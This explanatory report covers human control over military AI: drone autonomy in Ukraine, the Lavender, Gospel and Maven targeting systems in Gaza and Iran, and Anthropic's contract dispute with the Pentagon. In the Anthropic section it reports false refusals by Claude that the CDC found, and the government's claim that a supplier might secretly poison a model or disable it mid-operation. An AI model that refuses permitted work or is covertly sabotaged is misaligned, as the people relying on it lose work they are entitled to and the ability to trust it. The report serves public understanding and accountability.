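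A hypothetical example shows the pressure on a unit. The unit sends out 100 drones, 95 heading for soldiers and five, by mistake, for civilians. Jamming disconnects 60 per cent of the drones in each group from their pilots during the final approach. Pilots who still have a picture at close range always recognise civilians. From further away, before the jamming begins, they spot only three of the five mistakes. No drone that completes its attack misses.

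| Result | Pilot steers to the end | Pilot picks the target, drone finishes alone | Drone picks the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits soldiers | 38 | 95 | 95 |
| Hits civilians | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Pilot calls off the attack | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Lost to jamming | 60 | 0 | 0 |

If the pilot has to steer the drone all the way to the target, the unit loses 57 lawful strikes, and it would notice those losses far more than the civilians it spared. Letting the drone finish the attack alone recovers all 57 but also leads to two strikes on civilians, because nobody can call off an attack once the link is lost. Letting the drone choose the target as well recovers no more strikes in this example and harms more civilians. It would help the unit only if jamming reached so far that the pilot never saw the target, or if the unit had more drones than pilots.

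Drones that complete an attack on their own after a pilot has picked the target are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, both armies had until then used machine vision at scale only for this final stage. Jamming also doesn't always force a choice between keeping human approval and hitting the target, because both sides fly some drones that receive the pilot's commands through a thin optical fibre instead of by radio. The fibre limits their range and can snag.

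Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). Troops upload video of each strike, and specialists at Brave1, a government-backed technology programme, check it. The video makes these figures more reliable than most wartime claims, but the ministry is measuring its own success, and it offers the data to allies in exchange for help with weapons. A hit doesn't always destroy the target. The count can't give a hit rate without the number of drones launched, and it doesn't show how many drones finished their attacks without human control. In October, any rule on human approval would have had to cover more than 8,000 strikes a day.

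### The drone without an antenna

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap mass-produced attack drone, killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators told the New York Times that the drone had chosen its final target itself. It had a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna for contact with an operator. It was flying in a group of about six drones, none of which were transmitting.

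The drone's computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code listing the objects the drone was to attack. They think an operator sent the drone to the petrol station, where its software was to choose a target, probably the propane tanks. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), the drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering.

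The evidence comes from one side of the war. Reporters photographed the Nvidia computers in two other drones, but the published article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The missing antenna proves little by itself, since a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without one. But a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need a computer that recognises propane tanks, and the code is the strongest evidence that this one was meant to choose its own target.

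This drone's builders left out the part that would have let a person approve the final target, so nobody had to override or switch off that approval. Human approval protects civilians only if the person giving it wants to spare them. A pilot might have steered around the building or turned away from the people beside it, but might also have carried out the attack as planned, because a person had already picked a petrol station in a city. The acting mayor told CNN that Russian drones had hit the city's petrol stations 54 times in 24 days that July.

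Ukraine is also moving toward autonomous targeting. In July 2026 Fedorov, who had asked DJI to block Russia's drones and later became defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. By late August, no deaths from those tests had been reported.

### What a maker can still do after the sale

Nvidia had no more control over its computer than DJI had over its drones. Nvidia does not sell the model in Russia, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that resellers offer it. The computer costs a few hundred dollars, and Ukrainian investigators have linked it to four families of Russian weapons. A technical limit would be difficult to design, because the same hardware can run software that recognises propane tanks or parcels.

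After a sale, a maker can still withhold support such as repairs and updates, but this affects hobbyists more than armies. DJI refuses to service military drones, for example, but Mezha reports that Russian units collect hundreds of downed or abandoned Mavics and strip them for parts. An AI supplier that runs its model on its own servers has more control than DJI because it can cut off a customer's access to the model.

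A limit built in by the manufacturer works best on people who would otherwise break a rule through ignorance or carelessness. Most drone pilots near an airport don't want to hit an aircraft, and a drone that stops at the edge of restricted airspace prevents their mistakes. Soldiers who want to attack have the time and motive to get around the same limit. Better protection against tampering would make this harder, but DJI's experience in Ukraine suggests that an army will go to considerable trouble and expense for a useful drone. Manufacturers have even less influence when an army orders drones built to its own design, because the army decides which limits to include.

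## Targeting constraints in Gaza and Iran

In the wars in Gaza and Iran, soldiers have used software that finds targets far faster than people can. The Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender and the American system Maven recommend targets, and a human decides whether to attack, so none of them is an autonomous weapon. But their users work with numbers that an autonomous weapon would also need, such as the score at which someone counts as a fighter and how many civilians may die in one strike. Commanders under pressure can change those numbers with an order, and there is good evidence that they did so in Gaza.

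### What Gospel and Lavender do

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings to bomb, and the Israeli military acknowledges using it. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes a November 2023 statement by the military's spokesperson that the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said earlier that year that the military once created as few as 50 targets a year in Gaza. During an 11-day operation in 2021, its AI produced 100 a day.

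Most public knowledge of Lavender, a system that rates people, comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. The investigation's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting.

By their account, the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence division that developed Lavender, describes a similar machine and suggests signs to look for, such as changing phones every few months. One officer said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war.

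Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted an officer when the person came home. Targets were easier to find at home, but their families were often there too.

The people who trained Lavender influenced who would score highly, whatever threshold officers later chose. A source who worked with them said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The software would then give higher scores to civilians who communicated like those employees.

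### What the officers reported and what the military denies

The New York Times later examined many of the same practices. For Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymously, and reviewed dozens of military records. The two investigations compare as follows:

| Figure in the Lavender report | Who gave it | Other evidence |
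|---|---|---|
| Up to 37,000 people marked as suspected militants | Four officers | The military denies that a kill list existed |
| About 10 per cent marked in error | Officers describing an internal check of several hundred names | No published test |
| About 20 seconds of human checking per target | One officer | At least eight officers told Kingsley that checking varied from unit to unit |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two officers, one for each number | Kingsley describes a military order that set the limit at 20 |
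| More than 100 allowed for some senior commanders | Several officers | Four officers told Kingsley that superiors occasionally approved such strikes |

The limit of 20 has the strongest support, because the reporters confirmed the orders with officers who knew their content. The 20-second check has the weakest support. The Guardian's report of the officers' accounts, which Ednews reposted, relied on the same six people, so it adds no independent support.

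The military told +972 that its AI systems were "auxiliary tools" and that an analyst had to examine every target independently. According to The Conversation, the military described Lavender to the Guardian as "simply a database". It told the New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. But three officers said that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant if Lavender listed him.

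These accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because official policy could have required a proper check that overworked units skipped. The military also acknowledged that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October 2023, when a Hamas-led attack killed up to 1,200 people in Israel. It maintains that the new rules were lawful.

+972 Magazine's 2025 investigation *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* describes another loose limit, on how precisely officers had to know where a target was. A military intelligence source, also anonymous, says that when officers knew only roughly where someone was in a tunnel, the military bombed a radius of tens and sometimes hundreds of metres.

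### From a shortage of targets to a 20-second check

The pressure began with a shortage of targets. The air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, according to 11 officers and officials who spoke to Kingsley. Five officers described encouragement to propose a certain number of new targets each day. One member of the military's targeting division told +972, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate."

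One way to get more targets was to lower Lavender's threshold. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at him and his colleagues for more. When the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, he said, the system began to select police officers and civil defence workers as targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* warns that a low enough threshold could make a bombing campaign effectively indiscriminate. The certainty threshold in Arkin's governor has the same weakness.

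A lower threshold also makes the 10 per cent error rate out of date. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people score above 90, and 100 of them are not militants. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds 2,000 people, 600 of whom are not militants. The error rate is now 700 out of 3,000, or 23 per cent, but an officer who remembers the original test may still believe it is 10 per cent.

The military also raised the limit on civilian deaths. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk killing five, and rarely ten or more. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, an order set the standard limit at 20 and let mid-ranking officers approve strikes within that limit themselves.

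B. recalled a slightly different number and said that the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week, then rose again. The lower limit "made it really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house while the whole family was home. It restricted attacks as intended, but officers with targets to hit saw it as an obstacle.

A second limit, ordered on 8 October, lasted only two days. It allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, enough for 25 strikes at the maximum of 20 civilians each. The military attacked about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or roughly 430 a day. Many of these attacks will have endangered few civilians or none, but at that pace the daily limit could easily have stopped some. Officials described the limit as a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a law scholar at West Point, told the New York Times that mid-ranking officers might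 have mistaken it for a quota. If so, removing it also removed a possible incentive to kill more people.

As the number of targets grew, officers had less time to check each one. Before the war, an officer cross-checked evidence that a person was a senior militant. With Lavender, B. said, he spent about 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man, usually by listening to the target's voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that rate, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, whereas spending an hour on each name would take more than 18 working years.

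This check could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked the wrong man. B. said a common error arose when a militant gave his phone to his son, his brother or a stranger. He still defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Arkin makes a similar case for robots. The point about anger is fair, but a system without anger can still pick the wrong man, and a 20-second check would seldom reveal the mistake.

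The estimate of civilians in a building could also be wrong. Officers often lacked time to watch a building, so they used a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its prewar level. If use had fallen by three quarters, they assumed that three quarters of each building's residents had left. Sixteen people had lived in the Malaka family's house in Gaza City before the war, so the model would have predicted only a handful by 16 November 2023, when a strike aimed at a tunnel hit the house. But relatives had moved in, and 52 people were there. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. Officers using the model's estimate could still have approved the strike under a limit of five civilian deaths.

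None of this required deleting any code. Lavender still produced scores, an officer still approved each attack, and the limit on civilian deaths still existed.

Other causes contributed to the death toll. Just Security notes that Hamas hides among civilians and that Israel used bombs with a larger blast. Bombs of 1,000 and 2,000 pounds made up 90 per cent of the munitions Israel dropped in the first two weeks. The conflict monitor Airwars recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had documented anywhere. Its count cannot separate the effects of Lavender, the higher limits and the heavy bombs.

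From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. By late January they needed it for nearly all strikes on such militants. Some of +972's sources said American pressure was one reason for the military's restraint. One officer said the military stopped bombing low-ranking militants at home mainly to save munitions for a possible war in Lebanon. If he was right, the restraint served the military's own interest, as the working Minuteman lock had served Strategic Air Command's.

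### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used Maven in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said Maven also identified the unit best placed to hit a target and suggested how to attack. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes users planning strikes by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

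Maven helped select and rank around 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people were working at once and may have prepared some targets long before the war. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* puts the total for the first 100 hours at nearly 2,000. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that humans made the final decisions, according to The Washington Post (2026).

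On the first morning, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars (2026) estimates at least 157. Iranian state media reported 182.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and that old targeting data might be the cause. The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound and had been walled off from it about ten years earlier, but a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the school as part of the compound. The Decoder, summarising Los Angeles Times reporting, says the US military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. When Bloomberg asked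 the agency about flaws in its databases, a spokesperson pointed to its analysts' thorough work.

Three sources told CNN that senior officers, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development software. If this is true, it is the closest parallel in the Iran war to a weakened constraint. Unlike AeroVironment's laser, this software let users continue after a warning. Officers with hundreds of targets to prepare would have lost time by stopping.

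The evidence about AI is more mixed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Semafor's sources blamed human error, not AI. GZERO Media observes that people tend to blame AI when things go wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

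Palantir's reply is consistent with the database error, since Maven could have worked as designed and still passed on a wrong entry. The reply does not show whether the system's speed discouraged people from checking. More automation might have helped. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare military databases with public services such as Google Maps and flag mismatches for human review.

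No official has publicly confirmed that anyone ignored warnings or relied too much on AI. By June the United States had said only that the explosion at the school "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. President Trump, who had first blamed Iran, said that month that "mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings.

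Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official said the delay since then was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. That may be true, but the command that held the findings had also carried out the strike. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told staff to keep the nearly finished report private until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

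### The case for flexible limits

Armies have good reasons to vary their limits on risk to civilians. A senior Israeli officer told the New York Times that the leadership changed the rules on 7 October because it believed the country's existence was at stake. Israel was fighting Hamas on its own territory and feared an invasion from Lebanon. A limit suited to a raid in a quieter period may leave soldiers unable to stop an attack on their own towns. An absolute ban on risking civilians would also reward an enemy for hiding among them. The laws of war allow commanders to weigh military need against risk to civilians, and commanders are supposed to answer for the result.

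In the American campaign against Islamic State, the limit on civilian deaths depended on the target, and a senior commander could approve exceptions. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander of the campaign, said in 2021 that the number of civilian deaths allowed in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, while for Osama bin Laden it would have been 30. To carry out a strike that might kill 15 civilians, Gersten needed special permission from the head of Central Command, which moved the decision to someone more senior and further from the fighting.

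Israel's order moved many decisions down to mid-ranking officers. The officers who spoke to +972 also said the limit applied to every suspected junior militant, without anyone weighing the value of killing that particular person. The military denies this and says it assesses each target individually. If the officers are right, the military was using a number meant as a maximum instead of judging whether each strike was proportionate.

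Speaking to +972, a source criticised the strikes on junior militants' homes and compared them to Palestinian militants bombing Israeli soldiers' family homes when the soldiers were back for the weekend. The Israeli military seems very unlikely to accept a rule that would let militants kill up to 20 civilians for each of those soldiers.

Accountability also requires reviewing the results of strikes. Eleven officers told the New York Times that the Israeli military's reviews rarely tried to count the civilians a strike had killed, so officers could hardly tell whether their estimates were accurate. By December 2024 the military was known to have dismissed only two officers over the air campaign, both for a strike that killed foreign aid workers, and nobody faced charges. A military panel was investigating hundreds of other strikes. One intelligence officer told +972 that he once added about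 1,200 people to the home-tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the pace of attacks had dropped. He said he later came to see this as a serious decision.

### What outsiders could find out

Outsiders have been much better at establishing what a strike did than why it happened. In Minab, footage showed a Tomahawk, a missile that Iran does not have, and satellite images showed the school's wall and separate entrance. In Gaza, relatives could name the dead. But photographs don't show Lavender's threshold on a given day, how long an officer spent checking a name, or whether someone dismissed a warning. Journalists learned about these things only because soldiers talked, often against orders.

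From November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the phone model was producing dangerously poor estimates of civilian numbers. Analysts in the Israeli air force raised a similar alarm and asked for more drone surveillance. According to internal assessments, little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. Neither the officers nor the analysts could stop a strike, but American leaders had leverage they could use because the United States supplied many of the bombs.

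Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on old intelligence for the Minab strike showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department replied that it did not consider the mission's report credible. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the UN mission can compel the Pentagon to hand over its records.

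Congress has more power but had not obtained a public explanation. Six Democratic senators asked the Pentagon in March how and why the strike had happened, and lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Checks inside the military had also weakened. ProPublica found that Central Command's civilian-protection team had shrunk from ten people to one before it regained a few posts for the war. Nine months after Minab, the public had no report comparable to the NTSB's on the Tempe crash, and no official account of who had approved the target or what checks they had made.

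## Anthropic, its competitors and the Pentagon

The Israeli and American militaries set the limits on their own targeting software, but a company that supplies AI to an army can add others through its usage policy. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the AI company Anthropic three days to drop two such limits, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Two federal courts, applying different laws, then reached opposite conclusions about whether the department could do so.

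### Two limits in a contract

Claude, Anthropic's main product, is a large language model, a system that is trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Much of what the public knows about its military use comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out mostly undisputed facts.

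American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models made for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two limits were in force the whole time, and the Pentagon recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March 2026.

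Anthropic had already loosened its policy for military customers, allowing them, for example, to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every remaining restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

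On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, extended this demand to every contract through which the department buys AI services. His memorandum on AI strategy required each contract to include an "any lawful use" clause. The requirement appears under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

An "any lawful use" clause removes every limit stricter than the law. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's approval rules allow them, so putting Claude in charge of one could be lawful. Where the law is unclear, the Pentagon's lawyers would interpret it first, often in secret.

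Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". He said Anthropic based the proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise.

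The weapons limit did not stop soldiers from using Claude to help plan attacks, so it presumably would not have applied to a strike like the one in Minab, where humans made the final decisions.

The Pentagon said it did not want the forbidden uses anyway. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the limits would have restricted it little in practice. But the Pentagon also objected to a supplier having any say in the matter, and Parnell's statement did not bind his successors.

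### The February ultimatum

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

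Lin found the two threats inconsistent, because one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other implied that Anthropic endangered it. They are easier to reconcile than she acknowledged, since a military that depends on a supplier has more to fear if that supplier is unreliable. But at the meeting, the Pentagon raised no concern that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

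The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that he would never let a "radical left, woke company" decide how the military fights. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but Anthropic had to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

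The negotiations continued even after Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What a supply-chain risk designation does

Designating a company a supply-chain risk lets the Pentagon keep the company's products out of sensitive systems, including products built into another contractor's software. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Pentagon relied on two laws and applied the designation to all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services.

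The older law, section 3252, concerns national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons. It defines the risk as the chance that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. An article in Lawfare traces the law to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified Pentagon networks.

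The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition covers sabotage by "any person" and also attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a product. This broader wording may have made the Pentagon's case easier.

Action under either law is much more severe than not renewing a contract. Anthropic estimated that the combined measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so the estimated loss is at least 20 times as large. Other suppliers will notice that a buyer with this power can make a constraint very expensive to keep.

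The formal case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation and had the necessary expertise.

Even if Michael was sincere, he had a conflict of interest, because he was judging how dangerous a company was while negotiating with it, and the designation gave his side more bargaining power. An official outside the negotiation would have had less reason to treat a refusal to sign as a security threat.

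### A limit that Anthropic could not enforce

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if someone crossed the company's red lines. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could do either.

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. The military version has some of this training, but its software only gives each request a risk score. It cannot block requests, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

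Anthropic also cannot see what military users ask Claude. It delivers a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, which tests it and decides whether to put it into service. After that, the model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Updating it requires training a new model, which goes through the same testing.

The limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance were therefore "purely contractual", as the district court put it. If an officer had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, the usage policy would not have stopped the weapon from firing, and Anthropic might never have found out.

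Anthropic could still have learned of a breach from a contractor, a journalist or a soldier. Asking business partners was one of the few ways it could check how customers used its product. But when an Anthropic executive asked a company that supplied software to the Pentagon about Claude's use in a military operation, Michael cited this in his memorandum as part of Anthropic's "hostile posture". The court record does not explain what worried the executive, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

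### The supplier's dilemma

The dispute shows a dilemma facing any supplier that wants to restrict what an army does with its AI. Unless the supplier can enforce a limit, it has to trust the army to comply. But any means of enforcing the limit could fail or be misused during an operation, which looks to the army like a risk of sabotage.

| How the limit works | What the supplier can do | What the buyer may fear | Protection if the buyer wants to break the limit |
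|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term only | Sue or stop supplying new models, if it learns of a breach | A legal dispute | Weak |
| Refusals trained into the model | Shape the model's behaviour before delivery | Unexpected refusals in combat | Better, until the buyer changes models or finds a way round |
| Model runs on the supplier's servers | Monitor use and cut off access | Losing the model in mid-operation | Strongest, provided the supplier acts |

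Anthropic's two limits were of the first kind. The fear Michael expressed in his memorandum would have made more sense for the third.

As the lawsuit went on, the government moved towards the second. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the danger of updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model to reflect its own moral and policy judgments.

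Part of this worry is reasonable. Tests cannot cover every situation in a war, and a refusal that never appeared in testing could lead to deaths. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude would not answer some of its requests because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix these false refusals.

But the same worry applies to any company's language model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. Its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic. Yet a company planning secret sabotage would gain little from announcing its objections and offering to leave.

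According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time for permission to cross a red line. In his memorandum, he described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits.

The offer would have given the supplier one of the keys to an override. In Arkin's design, both keys could belong to people who wanted the same mission to succeed. Anthropic would have been more independent, but its staff would have had to judge an operation they knew little about, perhaps within minutes. The Pentagon had good reason to reject this, because a commander whose unit is under attack cannot wait for a company's lawyers, and voters cannot remove the employee who makes the decision.

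### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California under the older law and one in Washington under the newer. In its brief to the Washington court, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that the designations rested on different statutes. The rulings differ as follows:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
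| Law | Section 3252 | Supply chain act of 2018 |
| Decided by | One judge | Three judges, 2 to 1 |
| Was there a risk of the kind the law covers? | No | Yes |
| Did the government violate the Constitution? | Yes | No |
| Result | Sets aside the designation and blocks the wider bans | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain |

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert attacks. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and in her view a supplier does not become an adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". She also found that the Pentagon had ignored its own safeguards. The law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and she found no discussion of such measures in the record.

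Lin concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means.

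The government argued that ordinary means were not enough, because Claude could still reach military systems through subcontractors. This is a more practical argument than the one about secret sabotage. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum did not include the subcontractor argument and that existing procurement rules already appeared to deal with risky subcontractors.

The appeals court was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

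At the hearing in May, two of the three judges focused on how unpredictable AI is. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Gregory Katsas as saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and Neomi Rao as calling it a "fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

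The judges split the same way in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote for himself and Rao, and Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued presence in its systems as a national security risk. The majority also found that it was the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology and that Hegseth had broken neither the 2018 law nor the Constitution.

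The two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin thought the government would not have imposed these penalties if Anthropic had refused quietly. The appeals majority attributed the designation to the contract terms Anthropic refused, not to anything the company had said (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The government may have had both motives. Hegseth threatened the designation over the terms, but when he announced it he also attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric".

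Judges have good reason to be cautious about overruling a defence secretary on how to equip an army. But Katsas and Rao worried that Claude was unpredictable, and so are the models the Pentagon kept. Lin had much more convincing evidence on whether Anthropic could or would sabotage its product. The appeals ruling still matters more for suppliers of military AI, because it lets the Pentagon base a security designation on a supplier's refusal to accept its terms.

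The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words indicated which threats it had in mind.

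On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same panel or by the full appeals court. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, a group of former national security officials and some Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

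The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the September ruling stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and those of its contractors.

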